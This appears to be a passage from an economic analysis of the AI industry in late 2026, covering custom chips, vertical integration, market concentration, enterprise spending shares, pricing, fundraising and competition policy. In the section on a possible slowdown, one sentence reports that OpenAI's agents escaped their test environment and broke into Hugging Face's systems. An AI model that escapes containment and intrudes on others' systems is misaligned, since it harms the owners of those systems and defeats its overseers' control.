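Custom chips give large firms a saving that small ones cannot get, because a chip costs the same to design however many the firm uses. Suppose a new design costs $1 billion a year to develop and cuts the cost of the work it takes over by 20 per cent. It pays for itself only if that work would otherwise have cost more than $5 billion a year. Anthropic's compute costs were running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, so it could pass that threshold by moving a small part of its work to the new chip.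 Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, so it would fall far short.

AI may be making chips cheaper to design. OpenAI and Broadcom automated parts of the design of Jalapeño, a chip for running models, and finished it in nine months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Anthropic is also testing how much its models can help design chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. If these methods spread, smaller firms may be able to afford their own chips.

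Firms that design their own chips still need other companies to make them. Anthropic says in its filing that it depends on a small group of chip and memory makers, most of them in East Asia (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*). Even Google pays a margin to Broadcom, which develops and supplies its TPUs. A firm that designs its own chips replaces Nvidia's margin with smaller or less visible ones, and it risks ending up with a design that does not suit the models it is building two years later.

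### When a merger ties a product to one model

An AI product maker that merges with a model developer also loses the freedom to choose the best model each month. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, uses models from several developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a merger is worthwhile.

In their model, a developer charges a deployer, the company that makes the product, a fee w for each use. The deployer earns r from each use and spends money adapting the model to its product. If E measures how easy the model is to adapt and c scales the cost of adapting it, the deployer's best level of quality is

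Q = E(r − w) / (2c)

People use the product in proportion to its quality. A lower fee makes adaptation more profitable, so a merger that removes the fee raises quality.

A competing developer arrives in the second period and charges a low fee. Its model is easier to adapt if the first developer has published more of its tools and methods, but experience with the first developer's model makes it cheaper to stay. Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm has to keep using its own model.

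The table uses numbers from one of their illustrations. Users pay 5 per use, the high fee is 2.5 and the low fee is 0.5. Without experience, using its model in the first period doesn't help the merged firm in the second. With strong experience, its model becomes about 2.1 times as easy to adapt.

| | Quality in the first period | Quality in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms; the deployer switches to the rival | 3.1 | 14.1 |
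| Merged firm, no benefit from experience | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Merged firm, strong benefit from experience | 6.3 | 13.3 |

The merger doubles quality at first, but without useful experience it more than halves quality later. With these numbers, the merger lowers the two firms' combined profit unless experience makes the model at least 1.8 times as easy to adapt, and it leaves customers worse off unless the figure is at least 2.1.

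Xu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They propose a way to measure the effect of experience but do not measure it. They also assume that the two models are equally capable. In practice the leading labs have overtaken one another every month or two, so a product tied to a single model could lose more than their example shows. The penalty is smaller if the merged firm can use a rival's model for some of its work, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do when they buy from Anthropic.

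### Integration as a competition problem

A merged firm might also deny its rivals chips, data or customers. Korinek and Vipra treat this risk, called foreclosure, as one of the two main threats to competition in AI. In 2024 they gave the example of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models and could have used that position to cripple OpenAI. Data could also be a bottleneck, because Google and Meta train models on material from their own platforms and large technology companies restrict other developers' access to their data.

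Korinek and Vipra also see benefits in integration. It removes multiple margins, as in the subscription example, and prevents what economists call hold-up. For example, a lab that has rewritten its software for one company's chips is in a weak position when that company raises its prices. This dispute doesn't arise if one firm owns both the lab and the chipmaker.

Foreclosure is a less immediate threat to Anthropic than it was to OpenAI in 2024, because Anthropic has several suppliers. A cloud company that refused to serve Anthropic would lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its own Anthropic shares. Slower delivery during a shortage is more likely than refusal, and much harder for a regulator to prove.

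Korinek and Vipra suggest that competition authorities examine investments and exclusive contracts as well as mergers. They want authorities to have stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, since a company may already have absorbed a rival's technology by the time a court undoes the deal. They also suggest rules like those for public utilities, which would require a dominant model's owner to treat similar customers alike. The results of Xu and colleagues are a reason to judge each merger separately, because the same kind of deal can help or harm customers depending on how much a deployer's experience is worth.

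### Who owns what in late 2026

Most of the largest AI companies already own several stages of the supply chain. In the table, only the Anthropic row is based on a company filing, as reported by Forlini. The chip entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI come from 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, and the other rows are based on press reports and products the companies sell publicly. "Own design" means that a firm has its own chip, even if that chip does only a small share of the firm's work.

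| Firm | Chips | Data centres | Models | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own design (TPU), with Broadcom | Owns, and rents out capacity | Gemini | Search, Gmail, YouTube |
| Amazon | Own design (Trainium) | Owns, and rents out capacity | Ergo | Online shop, cloud services |
| Microsoft | Own design (Maia) | Owns, and rents out capacity | MAI-Thinking-1 | Office, Windows |
| Meta | Own design (MTIA) | Owns | Muse Spark | Facebook, Instagram |
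| SpaceX's AI division | Buys from Nvidia | Owns, and rents out capacity | Grok | X |
| OpenAI | Own design (Jalapeño), with Broadcom | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Building a design team | Rents, and is starting to lease dedicated sites | Claude | Claude apps and coding tools |

These firms still depend on Nvidia even though they have their own chip designs. The largest cloud and internet companies, including the first four in the table, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the third quarter, more than half of its data-centre sales.

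The most integrated firms do not always have the strongest models. In late 2026 the best public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and of these only Google owns all four stages. Amazon also owns all four, but Ergo trails the best closed models by about six months. Meta and Microsoft have not turned their chips, data centres and huge numbers of users into a lead. Seven firms are too few for a statistical test, but they do show that a lab can reach the front with rented compute. Weaker research can easily cancel out a cost advantage worth two or three points.

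AI labs seem to integrate after they succeed. Anthropic started leasing its own sites and hired Amir Salek, who founded Google's chip business, only after its revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars a year. Nvidia's profits give labs a clear reason to integrate. Its net income in the third quarter was $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. If the surviving labs own chips and data centres in 2030, some will have bought them with money they made from their models.

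## What the market looked like in late 2026

In late 2026 many companies sold capable AI models, but most of what businesses spent on them went to two or three companies. Estimates for the whole market show that it became less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026, but the largest survey of company spending shows it becoming more concentrated again in the following months. Spending was close to Amodei's forecast of three or four firms, while prices and usage were closer to the open competition that Goldstein and Salib expect.

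### The whole market

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Du estimated the index for companies that sell access to language models by the token.

| Period | HHI | Equal firms that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
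| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Mid-2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The index fell by 54 per cent in three years. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 to 81 per cent. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months.

OpenAI's decline accounts for the whole fall in the index. Its squared share dropped from 4,225 to 1,156, which is more than the index fell. The other sellers' combined contribution rose from about 330 points to 930 as a few rivals became large.

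Du had no data on how many tokens each company sold, so he estimated market shares from proxies. The study's main data are the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's records of models, and 62 historical prices. The study covers token prices and excludes the monthly subscriptions that consumers buy for chatbots.

Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" and concludes that it is correcting itself, so competition authorities have less reason to hurry. That label relies on the old threshold for a highly concentrated market, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, and the AI market was still above it.

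### What businesses spend

The fullest survey of company spending is *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The table shows each AI company's share of business spending on APIs, which let businesses call models directly from their own software.

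| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| HHI from the three largest | 2,770 | 4,067 |

On this measure the market is almost as concentrated as Du's was in 2023, with Anthropic in OpenAI's old place. Menlo's earlier surveys had shown concentration falling. OpenAI had 50 per cent of the business market at the end of 2023 and 34 per cent a year later, according to Menlo (quoted in Willison 2024). By mid-2025 it had 25 per cent, behind Anthropic's 32 (Menlo Ventures 2025). The mid-2025 survey measured use, though, and a switch from use to spending favours a company with expensive models. That switch does not affect the rise from 2025 to 2026, because both figures measure spending.

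The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of companies' spending on models. The Decoder reports that a16z surveyed 100 executives at large companies, who expected OpenAI's share to be 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18 per cent each. In each investor's survey, its own company came first. But a16z's forecast still implies an HHI of at least 3,450, so the two surveys differ much more on which company leads than on whether the market is concentrated.

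The payments company Ramp counts how many of its customers pay each AI provider, not how much they spend, as The Decoder notes. Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure in April 2026. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) gives the August figures as 43.5 per cent for Anthropic, 39.7 per cent for OpenAI and 4 per cent for xAI.

The order changes again in VentureBeat's surveys. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of 162 companies on which platform they mainly used to build AI agents. Google comes first in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), but that survey counts customers of its cloud service as well as users of its Gemini models.

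| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of model spending expected for 2026 (The Decoder, from a16z) | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Firms that pay the company, August 2026 (方, from Ramp) | 43.5% | 39.7% | – |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Firms using it in production, September 2026 (VentureBeat) | – | 41% | 68% |

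Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. This fits Nadella's prediction that companies would want several suppliers, but Kharazian also thought firms might be trying out Anthropic before settling on one of the two.

Open-weight models accounted for 19 per cent of the tokens businesses used in 2026, up from 11 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. The two shares differ almost entirely because open models were cheaper. An average million tokens cost $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one, and at those prices 19 per cent of the tokens comes to 4 per cent of spending. According to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), the average open price had been $0.45 a year earlier, and use had since grown 22.5-fold. Spending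 on open models therefore grew about 6.5-fold even though their share of spending fell.

Chinese developers received 89 per cent of that spending. Moonshot's Kimi models accounted for 61 per cent, DeepSeek for 15, Z.ai's GLM for 11 and Meta's Llama for 7. These shares give an HHI above 4,100, so the market for open models is as concentrated by developer as the market for closed ones. This concentration affects buyers less, because several cloud companies can sell access to the same open model.

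All these shares depend on what counts as the market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. The labs' revenues are also difficult to compare because Anthropic reports some sales gross while other companies report such sales net, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting.

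### Who has held the best model

A market can have many sellers even if only a few firms can build the best model. One way to identify those firms is to count every company whose model led a widely used general ranking or test at some point in the year.

| Year | Firms | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3 |
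| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Menlo wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art in 2024, and TIME reported that a new version of Gemini had taken first place from GPT-4o on a popular leaderboard that November. The count of four leaders for 2025 is generous, because Grok 3 led the ranking based on users' votes only briefly, and Opus 4.5 led on METR's time horizons while Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on other tests. Google is counted for 2026 because it led early in the year. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first.

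The number of firms at the frontier grew from one to three or four, and has since fallen by one at most. The number of sellers grew much faster. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra had already counted 16 labs ahead of the original GPT-4. The 318 models in Du's sample are less varied than the total suggests, since Alibaba alone made 46 of them and Mistral made 25, but they still come from far more companies than the four that have ever led.

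Google had the best model for a while in the year to September 2026 but still lost more than half its share of API spending over that year. A large budget does not guarantee a lead. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* describes how Mark Zuckerberg personally contacted hundreds of researchers to try to catch up after Meta's disappointing Llama 4. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, thinks frontier models are so hard to build that the leading labs have a huge advantage, but he expects no company's lead to be permanent.

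### Entry, exit and mergers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires most of Inflection AI's staff and licenses its models |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's founders and licenses its technology |
| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and others found Safe Superintelligence |
| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders and licenses its technology |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
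| January 2026 | Z.ai and MiniMax sell shares in Hong Kong |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| October 2026 | Mistral releases the weights of Large 4 |
| December 2026 | Amazon releases the weights of Ergo |

The three start-ups that lost their leaders in 2024 had all been trying to train their own large models, which fits Korinek and Vipra's explanation of the deals. None of the four firms that have led the market has left it. SpaceX bought xAI, but Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so the purchase did not reduce the number of competitors.

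Most of the successful entrants since 2024 are Chinese. Amazon, which had sold its own models before, became competitive again among open developers with Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mistral had also kept releasing very large models. These firms increase the supply of good, cheaper models but not the number of firms at the frontier.

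Some well-known researchers have avoided direct competition. Axios reported that Yann LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company that would focus on reasoning about the real world. It also reported that established firms had an advantage because of the need for compute, data and the ability to sustain years of losses.

### Prices and margins

Du found that token prices fell about 600-fold, from $60 per million input tokens at GPT-3's launch in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices of the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models every 1.5 years, while those of top-tier models followed no steady trend. Prices fell fastest after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price and DeepSeek began selling a model for $0.14.

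The split between cheap and expensive models is probably real, but the rates of price change are unreliable. Du sorts models by price, so an expensive model that becomes cheap moves to another group instead of lowering its original group's average price. GPT-4 appears among the expensive models in one part of the study and at the start of the mid-range trend in another.

In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in January 2025 DeepSeek priced its rival R1 at $0.55. OpenAI could not count on its high price lasting or on keeping the market for reasoning models to itself. Du also takes the gap as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power and not cost, but R1's price reflects only what R1 cost to run, and o1 may have been a much more expensive model.

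Until the summer of 2026, cheap rivals had done little visible harm to the leaders. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no drop in the number of firms paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and gave this as the reason the two had not cut prices broadly. Soon afterwards, both companies cut API prices by about half, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article. It also says that growth in businesses' AI spending fell from 42 per cent in July to 1.5 per cent across August and September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) found that spending by the heaviest users had peaked in July.

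If prices halved and spending barely changed, use must have roughly doubled, which suggests an elasticity of demand of about 1. In Cournot's model, three identical firms would then keep a margin of 33 per cent, half of what Amodei's example requires. Use was already growing quickly, so the response to price alone was probably weaker, which would allow a higher margin. The cuts also did not apply to every model. Still, they are better evidence of how buyers respond to price than the long-run growth in use, because the price changed within a few months.

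Gross margins are harder to trace than prices, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published full accounts before 2026. Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's margin at about 30 per cent in late 2025, including the cost of free users. PitchBook (2026), writing before Anthropic's accounts were public, estimated Anthropic's margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It calculated that Anthropic would need a margin of 40 to 50 per cent and annual revenue of at least $345 billion by 2030 to justify investors' valuation of $965 billion.

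Sacra, a research firm, calculated that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. After paying for all its compute, including training, Anthropic had 52 per cent of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third. Its gross margin excludes training costs and should be higher, unless cloud companies' commissions or other selling costs offset the difference. The fall came mainly from $5 billion of short-term compute, so it does not show that competition cut the margin by ten points.

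Menlo's estimates can also help test whether spending on AI development is profitable. By September 2026, businesses worldwide were spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI, and developers were spending $102.5 billion a year on building models. Menlo concludes that each dollar of development brings in $1.70. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received only $122.7 billion of the business spending, or $1.20 for each dollar of development, before the cost of serving customers. To cover all $102.5 billion from business customers alone, they would need a gross margin of 84 per cent. The margin they actually need is lower, because consumers also bring in revenue and other developers account for part of the $102.5 billion. Even so, the figures support Ord's doubts more than Menlo's summary suggests.

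### Access to capital

Logarithmic returns make a lab's ability to raise money almost as important as its research. Anthropic has been exceptionally good at fundraising. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. It raised $65 billion in a single round in May.

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Some of the proceeds may have gone to existing shareholders, because the prospectus allowed them to sell shares alongside the company.

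OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share sale. Before Anthropic's listing, analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought going first could be decisive, because there might not be enough investor demand for two such sales. If they were right, the order in which the labs go public could shape the market regardless of whose models are better. A smaller lab would have even more trouble raising tens of billions of dollars.

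Anthropic's share structure makes the company difficult to take over. Under its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. The business partners that invested in Anthropic mainly hold shares without votes. Even after a crash in the share price, a buyer could not take over Anthropic with money alone, though insolvency might force it to accept a takeover.

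### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which many people want to slow down but no company can risk doing so alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took that position in its prospectus, accepting outside evaluators inside the company but saying it would adopt the petition's other measures only if the whole industry did.

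Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its frontier work after its agents escaped their test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Critics reply that a freeze among the largest firms would help the companies asking for it, by consolidating the leading labs' power just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The leaders could also gain financially. Amodei's stylised firm spends as much on training as it makes in profit, so its profit would double if an agreement stopped all training.

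That profit would last only if followers had to stop too. If the agreement instead held the leaders at their current level and let everyone else catch up, a lab with $100 million could match a frozen $1 billion model in about 27 months, at the rate Goldstein and Salib use. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models, as they did for earlier levels of ability. A rule that required expensive safety tests or a licence for every new model would instead favour large companies, which can spread those costs over more sales. So the critics' worry applies much more to some designs of a slowdown than to others, and the safety argument for a slowdown does not depend on which firms would profit.

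### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have examined the links between AI labs and large technology companies, but the best-known reviews left those links in place. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to share in revenue or influence some decisions, and required the labs to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could limit other developers' access to compute and talent and make it harder for the labs to change suppliers. They did not conclude that the companies had broken the law.

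Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It then approved the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The CMA also found that it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic or Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

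The Inflection decision matters for the industry's structure because a merger test based on market share would catch even small acquisitions by the leaders. Under the 2023 US guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares, so by Menlo's figures, the index would rise by 110 points if Anthropic bought a lab with just 1 per cent of API spending. Hiring a lab's staff and licensing its technology can achieve much the same result with less scrutiny.

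Authorities have also acted on access to customers. In September 2025 a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised web search barred it from signing exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta's rules keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's business tools.

Corrigan argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) that governments should actively keep the market open to new firms, because competition makes established ones innovate. Goldstein and Salib advise leaving the market alone for now. Du's falling index supports their advice, but it stops in March 2026. In Menlo's survey six months later, three companies received 95 per cent of API spending.
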